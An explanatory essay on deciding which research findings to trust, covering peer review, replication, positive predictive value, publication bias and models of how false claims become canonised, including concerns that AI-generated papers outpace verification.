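# Deciding Which Research Findings to Trust When Plausible Papers Are Abundant

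## How a research claim becomes accepted knowledge

Scientific knowledge consists of the claims that researchers have come to accept after other researchers had a chance to examine them. A claim is a single statement that a paper presents as true, such as "drug X lowers blood pressure", and most papers contain several. Before a claim is accepted, it goes through a series of filters that let some claims through and stop others: an editor's first look, a review by specialists, and an attempt by another laboratory to get the same result. These filters developed when papers took people months to write. AI language models now produce plausible papers faster than specialists can check them, so deciding which findings to trust depends more than it used to on how the filters work and where they fail.

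### A claim at its source

In a hypothetical example, a sleep researcher suspects that a ten-minute walk after dinner helps people with insomnia sleep longer. She recruits 80 volunteers, randomly assigns half of them to take the walk for a month, and measures everyone's sleep. The walkers sleep 22 minutes longer on average.

The researcher who makes a claim is the first to check it. She knows more about the study than anyone else ever will, including which volunteers dropped out, which analyses she tried, and which readings came from a faulty sensor. But she also wants the result to be true more than anyone else does. Five statistical ideas describe what can go wrong at this stage, usually without any dishonesty on her part.

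Prior probability is how likely a claim seems to be true before a study tests it. If researchers have tested 100 home remedies for insomnia and 10 of them worked, a new remedy starts at roughly 10%. An evening walk may deserve a higher estimate, and a claim that people sleep longer when their beds face north deserves a much lower one. Nobody can look the number up, and specialists often disagree about it.

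The false-positive rate is the chance that a study of a worthless remedy reports an effect. Researchers conventionally set it at 5% by calling a result "statistically significant" only if chance alone would produce a gap at least that large less than 5% of the time. About five in 100 trials of worthless remedies will therefore report an effect. The chance that the walking claim is false is a different number, because it also depends on the claim's prior probability and the study's power.

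Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect that exists. Suppose the walk adds 10 minutes of sleep, and that sleep differs from person to person with a standard deviation of 45 minutes. A trial with 40 people in each group would then find a significant effect only about one time in six. Raising that to 80%, the usual target, would take around 320 people in each group. Significant results from small trials also tend to be exaggerated. With 40 people in each group, only a gap of about 20 minutes or more counts as significant, so any trial that finds a significant benefit will report about double the true benefit or more. Her 22 minutes could be one of these exaggerated results.

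P-hacking means trying several analyses and reporting the one that gives a significant result. Suppose a researcher testing whether a walk improves sleep measures total sleep, time taken to fall asleep, number of wakings, self-rated rest and morning mood. If the walk does nothing and the five measures vary independently, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. A reader told only about that measure will assume the chance of a false positive was 5%.

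Publication bias is the tendency for journals to publish positive results more often than negative ones, partly because researchers do not submit the negative ones. If twenty teams test a treatment that does nothing, one may find an effect by luck. If only that team publishes, anyone who searches the literature will find a single, successful trial.

The published record looks skewed toward positive results. Fanelli (2010), in *"Positive" Results Increase Down the Hierarchy of the Sciences*, sampled 2,434 papers across 20 disciplines whose authors declared that they had tested a hypothesis, and found that 84% reported full or partial support for it, ranging from 70% in space science to 92% in psychology and psychiatry. Studies with 80% power would support only 80% of their hypotheses even if every hypothesis were true. The comparison is rough, since Fanelli counted partial support as positive.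 Still, the 84% is hard to explain without some of the following: unpublished failures, flexible analysis, or a habit of testing only what one already believes. The count cannot separate these explanations.

### From the editor to the textbook

The researcher writes up her trial and sends it to a journal. An editor first checks, often quickly, whether the topic suits the journal, whether its readers would care, and whether anything is plainly wrong. Editors reject many manuscripts at this stage.

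If her paper passes the editor's first check, the editor sends it to two or three specialists for peer review, which journals made routine only in the 1960s and 1970s. The reviewers are usually unpaid and often anonymous. They judge from the author's text whether the methods support the conclusions. A good reviewer will notice that 80 volunteers is a small sample and may ask why the methods section lists morning mood when the results section omits it. Reviewers rarely work through the raw data, almost never repeat the experiment, and cannot see an analysis that the author left out altogether. Authors can also skip peer review, at least for a time, by posting a preprint, a paper made public before review, on a server such as arXiv. Readers of a preprint may therefore see a claim that only the author has checked.

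After a paper is published, other researchers read it, argue about it and cite it. A citation can mean that someone used the finding, needed a reference for a sentence in an introduction, or disagreed. Someone who later sees fifty citations cannot tell how many came from people who looked closely at the study.

Reproduction and replication are more demanding. In *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science*, Duede and Evans (2024) distinguish three tests that people often confuse. Reproduction means getting the same results from the same data and methods, in this case by rerunning the sleep researcher's code on her measurements. Replication means getting consistent results from new data with the same methods, so another laboratory would recruit new volunteers and send half of them out walking. Conceptual replication tests the same idea with different data and different methods. A third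 team might compare the sleep of people who walk a new dog every evening with that of people who have no dog. Duede and Evans regard findings that pass this last test as the most robust.

A single reproduction or replication, whether it succeeds or fails, does not settle whether a finding is true. Reproducing an analysis from the original data can expose coding errors but cannot correct for an unlucky sample. If the walk truly adds 10 minutes, a replication with another 80 volunteers would miss the effect about five times in six, so a failure would be only weak evidence against it. Duede and Evans argue that laboratories that share data, techniques and collaborators tend to confirm one another whether or not the finding holds elsewhere. Confirmation from an unconnected laboratory is therefore stronger evidence.

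Once several trials exist, a team may carry out a systematic review. The team searches for every study on the question under rules fixed in advance, grades the quality of each, and often pools the results. Pooling reduces the influence of chance in single trials, but it doesn't correct for publication bias, because the reviewers can't include results that were never made public.

In the last step, the claim enters textbooks. Textbook writers state it without hedges, students learn it, and researchers build on it without testing it again. The field has then canonised the claim, adding it to the canon, the set of claims the field treats as settled. Canons do change, though slowly. Korom (2018) compared 30 leading textbooks in economics, psychology and sociology from the 1970s and the 2010s and found that fewer than a third of the most-cited scholars kept that standing. This is weaker evidence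 of change in the claims themselves, since a textbook writer can keep an idea but stop citing the person who had it.

Few claims pass all these filters, and claims don't have to pass them in order. A textbook may include a striking result that nobody has replicated.

### Organised scepticism, the core and the frontier

The sociologist Robert Merton's *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942) is the classic account of why scientists examine one another's work. It describes four norms that scientists hold themselves to. Universalism requires them to judge claims by impersonal criteria, regardless of who makes them. "Communism", in Merton's sense, makes findings common property, which obliges scientists to publish. Disinterestedness curbs the pursuit of private advantage. Organised scepticism asks scientists to suspend judgement and examine beliefs by empirical and logical criteria. It is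 "organised" because the institution expects it of all its members, rather than relying on a few who are sceptical by temperament.

Merton credited the apparent rarity of fraud in science to "the exacting scrutiny of fellow experts", since he saw no good evidence that scientists were more honest than other people. He knew that careerists could advance themselves through "prolific but trivial publications", but thought spurious claims were mostly negligible. His confidence depended on experts having time to check each other's work. It looks less justified now in at least one respect, because paper mills, which sell fabricated or formulaic papers to people who need publications, have since found a steady market.

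Stephen Cole, in *Making Science*, divided knowledge into the research frontier, which is all the work still under evaluation, and the core, which is the small set of contributions that a field accepts as both true and important. Researchers make thousands of contributions each year, but only a handful reach the core. Wrong results stay out, and so do correct results that the field considers unimportant. Fanelli, who equates the core with the content of advanced university textbooks, adds that scientists eventually contradict or forget most of what appears at the frontier.

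The distinction matters because the solidity of a physics textbook is a poor reason to believe last month's physics papers. In work from 1983, which *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas* (2025) summarises, Cole combined citation counts with the content of textbooks and found that the core of physics changes more slowly than that of sociology. He attributed this to how far each field had codified its knowledge. The difference between fields may be much smaller at the frontier, where Fanelli notes that levels of disagreement might be similar in every field.

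Researchers neither use nor refute most frontier papers, and much of the filtering of research claims has happened this way. Ignoring weak work takes little effort, and it is safe as long as readers can still find the papers that deserve attention.

### Why nobody checks everything

Checking a paper takes far more work than reading it. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (Zong and Zhang, 2026) sets out eight levels of verification. The lowest is a note that the paper is relevant to a topic, and the highest is successful use in later work. The levels between include checking a single component, auditing the methods, running the supplied code, reproducing the analysis and replicating the study. In the evening walk example, the lowest level takes a few minutes, while a proper replication takes hundreds of volunteers and perhaps a year. Most readers therefore have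 to stay near the lowest level for most papers.

Scientists are short of expertise as well as time, so they have to trust one another to work at all. Duede and Evans point out that in fields such as genomics or high-energy physics, no single member of a team is likely to have all the skills needed to produce and judge a result. Written descriptions do not make up for the missing skills. Duede and Evans cite the TEA laser, a type of gas laser. As of 1975, nobody had built a working one without help from someone who had built one before.

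Readers use stand-ins for quality: the venue, the author's name and institution, the number of citations, and the polish of the prose and figures. There is some reason to use them, because each usually reflects earlier effort. A good journal's reviewers did read the manuscript, and a careful author has a record of careful work. But stand-ins are only indirect evidence about the claim itself, and trusting a name conflicts with Merton's universalism, the principle that claims should be judged regardless of who makes them. Zong and Zhang argue that readers rely on stand-ins partly because so much checking is never shared. One person tests a key step in a proof, another runs the code, and the results stay in private notes. Their paper is a proposal and does not measure how much checking goes unshared, though the pattern is familiar from reading groups.

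The labour of writing a paper was also an unintended filter. In *The Verification Bottleneck*, Achim (2026) builds this idea into an economic model of peer review. Ambitious work takes a weak researcher more effort to imitate than it takes a strong one to do, so an editor can learn something about quality from what authors choose to attempt. In the sleep example, a coherent manuscript with a sensible analysis used to show that its author could plan a trial, handle the data and keep working for months. People with a careless idea tended to give up before finishing.

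The effort needed to produce a paper held down the number of manuscripts that looked competent but were not, though it never caught honest mistakes or stopped paper mills. This filter weakens when papers become easier to produce, since in Achim's model weaker researchers can then imitate stronger ones more readily. Zong and Zhang similarly argue that presentation becomes a worse guide to reliability once anyone can easily generate fluent prose, clean figures and tidy equations.

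### Growth before AI

The literature was already growing quickly, by roughly 4 to 6% a year over much of the twentieth century, according to an estimate Achim cites. Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020), in *Growth rates of modern science*, combined four large publication databases reaching back to the seventeenth century. A single growth curve gave a rate of 4.10% a year, which doubles the literature every 17.3 years. A model that let the rate change between periods fitted better. It put growth since 1952 at 5.08% a year, which doubles the literature every 14 years, so half of everything ever published would be less than 14 years old.

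The averages combine fields with very different growth rates. *Literary runaway*, a study of reference lists in 30 disciplines, gives annual growth in articles from 2003 to 2019 as 1.49% in biochemistry and molecular biology and 13.18% in computer science.

Work cited by Bornmann and colleagues suggests that the growth in papers came mainly from growth in the number of researchers. Fanelli and Larivière followed the early careers of more than 40,000 scientists and found that output per scientist, adjusted for co-authorship, had not risen overall and had mostly fallen. If the extra papers did come from extra researchers, the number of people able to review papers grew roughly in step with the number of papers, and the system could expand for decades without running out of reviewers. Language models break that link by letting the same number of researchers write more. Large publishers now report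 submissions rising by about 20% a year or more, a rate that would double them in under four years.

The additional papers could report trivial true results that few people have reason to use, such as a thousand sound trials of slightly different evening walks. Or they could report interesting but uncertain results, which would matter if true but many of which are false, such as a thousand manuscripts that each report a cure for insomnia.

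## Two kinds of flood and the arithmetic of trust

How much to trust a positive finding depends heavily on how likely the claim was before anyone tested it. Two sets of trials can use the same methods, sample sizes and significance threshold, but nearly all the positive results in one can be true while most in the other are false. This follows from simple arithmetic, which also explains why a flood of trivial true results needs a different filter from a flood of interesting but uncertain ones.

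### The share of positive findings that are true

The positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of positive findings that are true. Statisticians already knew how to calculate it when the epidemiologist John Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, used it to argue that false findings outnumber true ones in much of biomedicine. He writes the prior probability as odds, R, the number of true claims a field tests for every false one. R is 9 if 90% of the claims are true, and 1/19, or about 0.053, if 5% are true. The false-positive rate is α, and power is 1 − β, where β is the chance that a study misses a real effect.

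For every false claim, then, the field tests R true ones. The true claims yield (1 − β)R positive findings on average, and the false claim yields α. Dividing the true positives by all the positives gives:

PPV = (1 − β)R / ((1 − β)R + α)

A positive finding is more likely true than false only when (1 − β)R is larger than α, where 1 − β is the study's power, R is the prior odds that the hypothesis is true, and α is the false-positive rate. With 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, the prior probability must be above about 6%.

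Suppose two batches of 1,000 claims are tested with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. Claims in the safe batch have a prior of 90%, such as claims that small variations on a treatment already supported by good trials will work. Claims in the long-shot batch have a prior of 5%, such as claims that untried compounds cure insomnia.

| | Safe batch | Long-shot batch |
|---|---|---|
| True claims among the 1,000 | 900 | 50 |
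| True claims that test positive | 720 | 40 |
| False claims that test positive | 5 | 47.5 |
| PPV | 99% | 46% |
| PPV after one successful replication | over 99.9% | 93% |
| PPV without replication, with 10% bias | 98% | 23% |

Replicating each of the 87.5 positive findings once, and keeping only those that pass, raises the share that are true from 46% to 93%. Of the 40 true findings, 32 pass and eight fail by chance, while about 2.4 of the 47.5 false ones pass by luck. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way*, extended Ioannidis's formula to any number of studies, and they warn that replication helps much less when studies are small. At 20% power, one successful replication would raise the share of long-shot findings that are true only from 17% to 46%.

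The last row of the table uses Ioannidis's term for bias, u. This is the share of analyses that should have come out negative but that researchers report as positive anyway, because of p-hacking, selective reporting or a flawed design. Bias rescues a few true claims that the study would have missed (uβR) and adds many false ones (u(1 − α)):

PPV = ((1 − β)R + uβR) / ((1 − β)R + uβR + α + u(1 − α))

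With u at 10%, the long-shot batch produces 41 true positives instead of 40, and about 138 false positives instead of 47.5. The safe batch's results barely change, because it contains few false claims that bias could turn into false positives.

### Thirty replications

Suppose a field can replicate 30 findings a year and picks them at random from the positive ones. In the long-shot batch, 66% of the positive findings go unchecked. If output grows tenfold with the same mix of claims, 97% of the 875 positive findings go unchecked. The replications still confirm about 11 true discoveries a year, but the number of unchecked false findings rises from about 31 to about 459.

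The share of tested hypotheses that are true may also fall. Arias-Castro (2016) showed that when a field tests far more hypotheses than there are real effects to find, it cannot reliably pick out the real ones, even if every researcher is unbiased. If none of the extra 9,000 hypotheses were true, the field would have 40 true positives and 497.5 false ones, a PPV of 7%.

In the safe batch, 96% of the positive findings go unchecked even before any growth, but this hardly matters. Thirty replications a year would test a false finding only about once every five years. About six of the thirty would fail each year, nearly all because the replication missed a true finding by chance. Replication adds little here, and it doesn't show which of the 725 findings are useful.

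If an editor receives both batches mixed together and accepts only claims that were likely to begin with, almost everything she publishes will be true, but she will reject all 40 surprising claims that are true. If she accepts only surprising claims, more than half of what she publishes will be false.

Sorting a flood of true but trivial results takes someone who knows the field well enough to say which ones matter, while sorting a flood of interesting but uncertain results usually takes new data to test which are true. The Scholarly Kitchen (2026), a blog about academic publishing, similarly lists ensuring reliability and establishing relevance as separate abilities, both scarcer than access to papers.

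### Which flood to expect

Seva Gunitsky, a political scientist, expects a flood of true but trivial results. In *The Age of Academic Slop is Upon Us*, written after three years as an associate editor at the journal *Security Studies*, he reports that submissions had risen to two or three times their usual level. Many were poor AI-generated manuscripts on subjects unrelated to the journal's. The editor-in-chief could spot these easily, and the share rejected before review rose to 75%.

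Gunitsky worries more about what competent researchers will do with the same tools. He cites Andy Hall, another political scientist, who used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to replicate and extend one of his own old papers on voting by mail in about an hour. Hall predicts that one academic will be able to write thousands of empirical papers a year. Gunitsky thinks hundreds is more plausible, and expects them to be methodologically sound, narrowly useful and mostly unread. He calls this system "Publish and Vanish". Reviewers would spend less time asking whether a paper is right and more asking why it matters, and readers would rely more on a journal's prestige.

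Gunitsky saw the flood of bad manuscripts firsthand. The flood of sound ones is a forecast that depends on researchers using AI agents to test hypotheses that are already likely to be true. Hall's demonstration was of this kind, since it started from a published result. An author who has an agent run 200 survey experiments and submits the ten that reach significance is testing unlikely hypotheses, and the finished papers would look just as competent.

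In *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery*, Ryan Cory-Wright has the opposite worry. He argues that AI systems can propose hypotheses faster than laboratories, clinical trials and peer reviewers can test them, leaving science with plausible results that nobody has verified. Geneticists faced the same problem long before language models. In Ioannidis's example, a study tests 100,000 gene variants for a link with schizophrenia, and about ten are truly linked to it. With 60% power and no bias, a variant that just reaches significance has roughly a one in 800 chance of being one of them. In an essay for Project Syndicate, Ioannidis called discovery "almost too easy" and suggested attaching a level of credibility to each finding, even if it is only 1%.

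Both floods could reach the same field at once. Extending established results would add to the safe batch, and searching large datasets for patterns would add to the long shots.

### What journals should select for

Economists and psychologists have modelled how research communities choose, and should choose, between importance and reliability. Ellison (2002), in *Evolving Standards for Academic Publishing*, divides a paper's quality into q, the importance of its main ideas, and r, everything that revision can improve, including robustness checks, extensions and the discussion of earlier work. Authors split a fixed amount of time between the two, and a paper is publishable if a weighted sum of q and r reaches a threshold. The weights are a social norm, and Ellison finds that many different norms can be self-sustaining. Authors spend more time on whichever quality referees value more.

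He then shows how the norm can drift. Referees learn the standard from how journals treat their own papers, but they slightly overrate their own work, so they conclude that the standard is higher than it is and hold other authors to that higher standard. Editors still have pages to fill, so they accept some papers that fall short, typically heavily revised papers with modest ideas. Referees who see this infer that craftsmanship counts for more than they had thought. Ellison built the model to explain trends such as the growth of the average article in *Econometrica* from 14.8 pages in 1975 to 31.1 in 1999. The model fits these trends, though other explanations might too. If he is right, journals have drifted towards rewarding the part of a paper that a language model can most easily supply.

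Frankel and Kasy (2022), in *Which Findings Should Be Published?*, consider a journal that aims to help the public make decisions when each publication uses up some attention. They conclude that the journal should publish a result when it changes what people should do by enough to justify that attention. Suppose health officials expect an evening walk to add no sleep, with a standard deviation of 10 minutes, and would recommend walks only if they came to expect at least eight extra minutes. A trial with 40 people in each group has a standard error of about 10 minutes, so the officials should give its result and their prior guess equal weight. A reported gain of 22 minutes would raise their estimate to 11 and change the advice. A gain of five would raise it only to 2.5 and leave the advice unchanged, so under this rule the journal would not publish that trial.

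But the published estimates are then too large on average. Frankel and Kasy prove that standard statistical inference stays valid only if the decision to publish ignores the result. They also find that some results that change nothing today are worth publishing, because a precise null result can stop people from overreacting to a noisy study later.

Their rule filters for relevance and assumes that researchers report their results honestly. *Publication Design with Incentives in Mind* (2025) drops that assumption. If a journal publishes only results above a cutoff, researchers who can manipulate their findings will push them just over it. In that model, the journal does best to set a higher cutoff and publish some of the results below it at random. This allows a little manipulation but reduces the number of dull papers.

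Lewandowsky and Oberauer (2020), in *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science*, propose selecting findings for interest before testing whether they are true. They simulated a community that runs 100 experiments, where 9% of the possible effects are real. In one version, researchers replicate every significant result before publishing it. In the other, they publish at once, and the community replicates only the findings that attract interest, which is modeled on citation counts in psychology. The community discovered the same number of true and interesting effects either way. Replicating first took about ten more experiments, roughly 10% of the total effort, because researchers also replicated findings that interested nobody. The extra effort rose to 50% or more when theories guided the experiments and the community also cared about well-supported null results.

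The paper raises two objections to publishing before replication. First, there would be more papers to review, at an estimated 16 hours each, or 188 hours in all, though this is still less than the time needed for ten replications. Second, readers tend to keep citing findings after a replication fails. The paper therefore suggests publishing unreplicated findings provisionally, with an embargo of perhaps a year on citation and media coverage, and publicly withdrawing any that fail to replicate.

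Both parts of this scheme work less well when papers take little effort to produce. The estimate of reviewing effort assumes that experiments take a lot of work, but an AI-assisted analysis may take an hour to produce and 16 to review. The simulation also doesn't limit the number of replications. If the community took an interest in one finding in ten, the long-shot batch would supply about nine candidates, well within a limit of 30 replications. If the batch grew tenfold, it would supply about 88, and two-thirds of the interesting findings would go unchecked.

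### How well the arithmetic holds up

The results depend heavily on the priors, which nobody knows. With the same power and no bias, a prior of 1% gives a PPV of 14%, and a prior of 10% gives 64%. Ulrich and Miller (2020), in *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability*, conclude that the share of true effects among those tested affects replication rates more than p-hacking and similar practices do. Ioannidis accepts that any estimate of the prior will be subjective, but argues that a rough estimate is better than ignoring the prior.

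In a response to Ioannidis's paper, Goodman and Greenland (2007) called the argument partly circular, because only study designs to which he had given a prior of at least 50% reached a PPV of 50%. They also objected that he treats all significant results alike. If readers of the long-shot batch trusted only results with a p-value below 0.001 (meaning that chance alone would produce so large a gap less than once in 1,000 trials), about 94% of those would be true, which is as good as a replication. But they would miss more than half of the 40 true findings. Ioannidis (2007) replied that his formulas work with any threshold, and that bias sets a limit on the PPV that better statistics cannot raise. Even with perfect power and no chance errors, the PPV cannot exceed R/(R + u), which is 34% for the long-shot batch with 10% bias.

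A further objection is that claims are rarely just true or false. An evening walk almost certainly changes sleep by some amount, and the useful question is how much. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *Let's stop talking about published research findings being true or false* (2017), points out that a statistical result is often only loosely connected to the scientific hypothesis behind it. Neves, Tan and Amaral (2022), in *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?*, tested whether the true-or-false simplification explains Ioannidis's pessimistic results. They reran his scenarios with simulated effects of every size, counting a claim as true if its effect exceeded a minimum worth caring about. In their version with a single bell curve of effects, the PPV of a well-run trial fell from 85% to 76%, and that of a small exploratory study of disease risks stayed at 12%.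 The simplification therefore does not explain the pessimistic results, though the assumptions about priors and bias still might.

Jager and Leek (2013) made the most direct challenge in *An estimate of the science-wise false discovery rate*, using 5,322 p-values from the abstracts of five leading medical journals between 2000 and 2010. Among significant results, false claims should produce p-values spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, while real effects produce p-values bunched near zero. From the share of p-values that were evenly spread, they estimated that 14% of the findings were false. Their method assumes that researchers do not p-hack. When they simulated researchers who ran 20 tests and reported only the smallest p-value, the estimates came out too low.

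Critics also objected that the p-values came from a mixture of study types and that several could come from one abstract. Schimmack and Bartoš (2023) addressed both points in *Estimating the false discovery risk of (randomized) clinical trials in medical journals* by using only clinical trials and one p-value from each abstract. They estimated that at most 13% of positive findings were false, with a range of 8% to 21%. This maximum depends on how often tests come out significant. Most positive findings can be false only if fewer than about one test in ten is significant, and they estimated that 30% were in these trials. Widespread p-hacking could push the share of false findings above the estimated maximum. They also found strong publication bias, since about 70% of the results reported in abstracts were significant, compared with the estimated 30% of all tests.

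These estimates contradict the title of Ioannidis's paper more than its contents. He put the PPV of a well-run trial at 85%, so 15% of such findings would be false, which is almost exactly what the later studies found in journals that publish many such trials. The disagreement is about the rest of the literature, where studies are cheaper, smaller and more exploratory, and where there is less evidence about how many findings are false. Hall and Hendricks (2020), in *High-throughput analysis suggests differences in journal false discovery rate by subject area*, applied Jager and Leek's method to 94 journals and estimated that 26% of findings in cancer journals were false, against 19% in general medicine.

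## Models of how claims, true and false, become accepted facts

A field usually accepts a claim as fact only after several teams have tested it and most of their published results agree. Repeated testing should remove false positives from first studies, but only if readers also see the tests that did not support the claim. Nissen, Magidson and colleagues (2016) modelled this process mathematically in *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* and found that publication bias can lead a field to accept many false claims as fact.

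Their example of a canonised claim is that an enzyme called Dicer starts RNA interference, a process that silences genes, by slicing double-stranded RNA into short pieces. No single experiment could test the whole claim, so laboratories tested parts of it in species from yeast to humans, and the field accepted it once the results agreed. The model therefore treats a claim's history as a series of different experiments, each of which supports the claim or counts against it.

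### A random walk between two thresholds

The model follows one claim, which is either true or false. The community starts with some belief that it is true, say 50%. Teams then test the claim one after another. A true claim gives a positive result with probability 1 − β, the power of the test, and a false claim gives one with probability α, the false-positive rate. Teams publish every positive result but publish a negative one only with probability ρ. The community revises its belief after each publication. Testing stops when belief rises above an upper threshold and the community canonises the claim as fact, or when belief falls below a lower threshold and the community discards the claim.

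Readers revise their belief by Bayes' rule, which is simplest to write in odds. A belief of 50% is odds of 1, and a belief of 80% is odds of 4. Each published result multiplies the odds by a fixed amount:

positive result: odds × (1 − β)/α

negative result: odds × β/(1 − α)

With 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, a positive result multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 16, and a negative result divides them by 4.75. A claim that starts at 50% rises to 94% after one positive result, falls to 77% after a negative one, and rises to 98% after another positive. On a log-odds scale, every positive result raises the community's belief by the same amount and every negative result lowers it by a smaller fixed amount, so the belief follows a random walk. If claims are accepted as fact at 99.9% and discarded at 0.1%, a claim that starts at 50% is accepted after three positives in a row or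 discarded after five negatives in a row.

Readers in the model mistakenly apply the rule as if teams published every result, because they cannot see how many negative results are missing. Hiding negative results helps true claims, which nearly always reach the canon, but it also helps false ones.

### How many negative results readers need to see

Tests of a false claim produce 95 negative results for every five positive ones, or 19 to one. Undoing the effect of one positive result takes about 1.78 negatives, because 4.75 to the power 1.78 is 16. If teams publish fewer than 1.78 of every 19 negative results, the published record pushes belief in the false claim upwards on average. The break-even point, calculated here from the model's update rule, is therefore a publication rate of about 9%:

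ρ = α ln((1 − β)/α) / ((1 − α) ln((1 − α)/β))

P-hacking sharply raises the share of negative results that teams must publish. If the real false-positive rate is 20% but readers still believe it is 5%, a false claim produces only four negatives for every positive, and readers weigh each result as before. Teams would then have to publish 1.78 of every four negatives, or about 44%, to stop the false claim from drifting towards acceptance.

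At the break-even point, just under half of false claims still enter the canon, so keeping them out requires a higher rate. The table shows the share of false claims that enter the canon, calculated with the same rule for claims that start at 50%, with 80% power and thresholds at 0.1% and 99.9%.

| Negative results published | False claims canonised, 5% false-positive rate | False claims canonised, real rate 20%, readers assume 5% |
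|---|---|---|
| 5% | 91% | over 99% |
| 10% | 42% | over 99% |
| 20% | 6% | 95% |
| 30% | 1% | 80% |
| 100% | under 0.1% | 5% |

Nissen and colleagues likewise find that many false claims become accepted as fact when ρ is below 0.2 or 0.3, depending on the thresholds. A University of Washington press release, *Does 'publication bias' affect the 'canonization' of facts in science?* (2016), restated this as a rule that "often 20-30 %" of negative results must be published. The rule holds for honestly run tests with good power, but it fails badly when readers underestimate the false-positive rate (right-hand column).

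A stricter standard of proof does not solve the problem either. When published results tend to raise confidence in a false claim, requiring more evidence to accept or reject it makes the outcome depend more on that tendency and less on luck, so the claim may become more likely to be accepted. In one case that Nissen and colleagues work through, with a false-positive rate of 25%, requiring more evidence increased the number of false claims accepted as fact whenever teams published less than about 30% of their negative results.

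They also find that the community's starting belief usually matters little. In a single study, the prior probability largely decides how far to trust a positive finding. Repeated testing weakens that influence, but the mix of true and false claims accepted as fact still depends on the prior. Suppose a field tests 1,000 long-shot claims, 50 of them true, until it has settled every one, and publishes 20% of its negative results. If readers initially give each claim a 50% chance of being true, the field accepts about 57 false claims along with the 50 true ones. If they start at a realistic 5%, it accepts about 19 false claims.

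Estimates of how many negative results researchers publish vary widely. Nissen and colleagues cite a review of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. Companies and researchers published 37 of the 38 positive trials, but only three of the 24 negative ones as negative. They recast five more as positive, which does more damage in the model than leaving them unpublished. *Publication bias in the social sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) followed 221 survey experiments whose full history could be traced. According to Time magazine, about 20% of the null results were published, against about 60% of the strong ones. A null result was therefore one-third as likely to be published as a strong one, which would be enough to keep out most false claims if the tests were honest and had good power. *The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments*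 (Moniz, Druckman and Freese, 2025) extended the study and found a similar pattern, with some improvement.

Political science looks much worse. Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026), in *It must be very hard to publish null results*, used a language model to classify the abstracts of about 100,000 articles. Fewer than 2% of the statistical articles reported only null results. Assuming that 75% of tested hypotheses are true and that tests have 25% power, they estimate that a study with five null results has a 3.8% chance of being published with any of them in its abstract. That figure is only loosely comparable to ρ, because it covers whole studies and omits null results reported outside the abstract. At 25% power, however, a negative result is only weak evidence against a hypothesis, and the model's break-even rate rises from 9% to 36%.

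Editors may want negative results about a claim that most researchers already believe, because such results are surprising, and this may help keep false claims out of the canon. For example, early papers on the idea that animals prefer symmetrical mates all reported strong effects, and negative findings appeared once the idea was established. When Nissen and colleagues ran a version of the model in which ρ, the probability that a negative result is published, rises with belief in the claim, far fewer false claims reached the canon. But they add that in their experience, even corrections of blatant errors rarely appear in journals as prestigious as those that published the original.

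### What replication adds when true claims are rare

*Replication, Communication, and the Population Dynamics of Scientific Discovery* (McElreath and Smaldino, 2015) models a whole community working on many hypotheses at once. In each period, a researcher either tests a new hypothesis or replicates a published one. Each hypothesis has a tally, its published positive findings minus its published negative ones, and the model gives the probability that a hypothesis with a given tally is true.

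When true hypotheses are rare, one replication is far from enough. McElreath and Smaldino estimate that fewer than one in 10,000 hypotheses is true in broad searches for genes linked to a disease. Even if one in 1,000 is true, with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, one positive finding raises the probability from 0.1% to only 1.6%. A second raises it to 20%, a third to 80% and a fourth to over 98%. McElreath and Smaldino also tried a harsher setting, with 60% power, a 10% false-positive rate and few negative results published, in which a rare hypothesis needed a tally of at least five before it was more likely true than false. Replication is least efficient in the fields that need it most, because the conditions that make first findings unreliable also make replications unreliable.

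More replication gave more hypotheses high tallies, but it had surprisingly little effect on how far to trust a given tally. A hypothesis with a tally of three was about as likely to be true whether its field replicated often or seldom. The false-positive rate and the share of tested hypotheses that were true had the most influence. McElreath and Smaldino therefore recommend measures against p-hacking and better theory, which filters out bad ideas before anyone tests them.

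They found that readers usually learn more from a published failure to replicate than from a successful replication, even when the replication has less power than the original study. Readers learn very little from a negative result on a new hypothesis. If only one new idea in 1,000 is true, a failed first test lowers its probability only from 0.1% to 0.02%. In the model, publishing all negative results on new hypotheses could even do harm, because researchers who pick hypotheses to replicate at random would spend most of their time on ideas that had already failed.

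Nissen and colleagues dispute the second point, arguing that it depends on readers who look only at the tally of positive minus negative results, which discards information. With a 1% false-positive rate and 30% power, one negative result slightly lowers the odds that a hypothesis is true, while three positives and four negatives raise them about 6,750-fold, yet both give a tally of −1. In their own model, publishing more negative results always reduced the number of false claims accepted as fact, though they acknowledge that a larger literature is harder to search.

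The two papers agree that negative results are most valuable when they concern a claim that positive findings already support. A field with limited time to write up negative results would do best to start with those about claims that researchers are beginning to rely on.

Both models hold the error rates fixed. In a later paper, Smaldino and McElreath's *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, laboratories with high output attract imitators, and their students start laboratories that use the same methods. As a result, methods deteriorate and false discoveries multiply, without anyone intending it. Replication slows the decline but does not stop it. If this is right, rewarding quantity pushes a field from the left-hand column of the table towards the right-hand one.

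### Several papers, one piece of evidence

Each step in these models is a new test. If several papers draw on the same evidence and readers count each as a separate test, they become more confident in the claim with each paper, even though the later papers add no evidence.

Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, argues that AI systems make it likely that false claims will become accepted. Systems that search the literature, propose hypotheses and write papers all read the same published record, which contains too few reports of failures. Several systems may therefore find partial support for the same false claim, and later systems may cite their papers as independent evidence. In a special case that Chauhan calls "replication laundering", one AI system cites another's claim as prior evidence, and the claim is later counted as a confirmation although nobody has run a new experiment. She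 also gives the example of ego depletion, the idea that willpower runs out with use, which a system could revive by retrieving only the early positive studies.

Counting restatements as independent evidence can greatly inflate confidence in a claim. Take a claim with a 5% prior, tested with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. One positive result raises the claim's probability to 46%, and three independent positives raise it to about 99.5%. If the second and third papers only restate the first, the probability stays at 46%, but a reader who counts papers will put it at 99.5%. A fourth copy would take that reader past the 99.9% threshold, and the community would then accept as fact a claim that is slightly more likely false than true.

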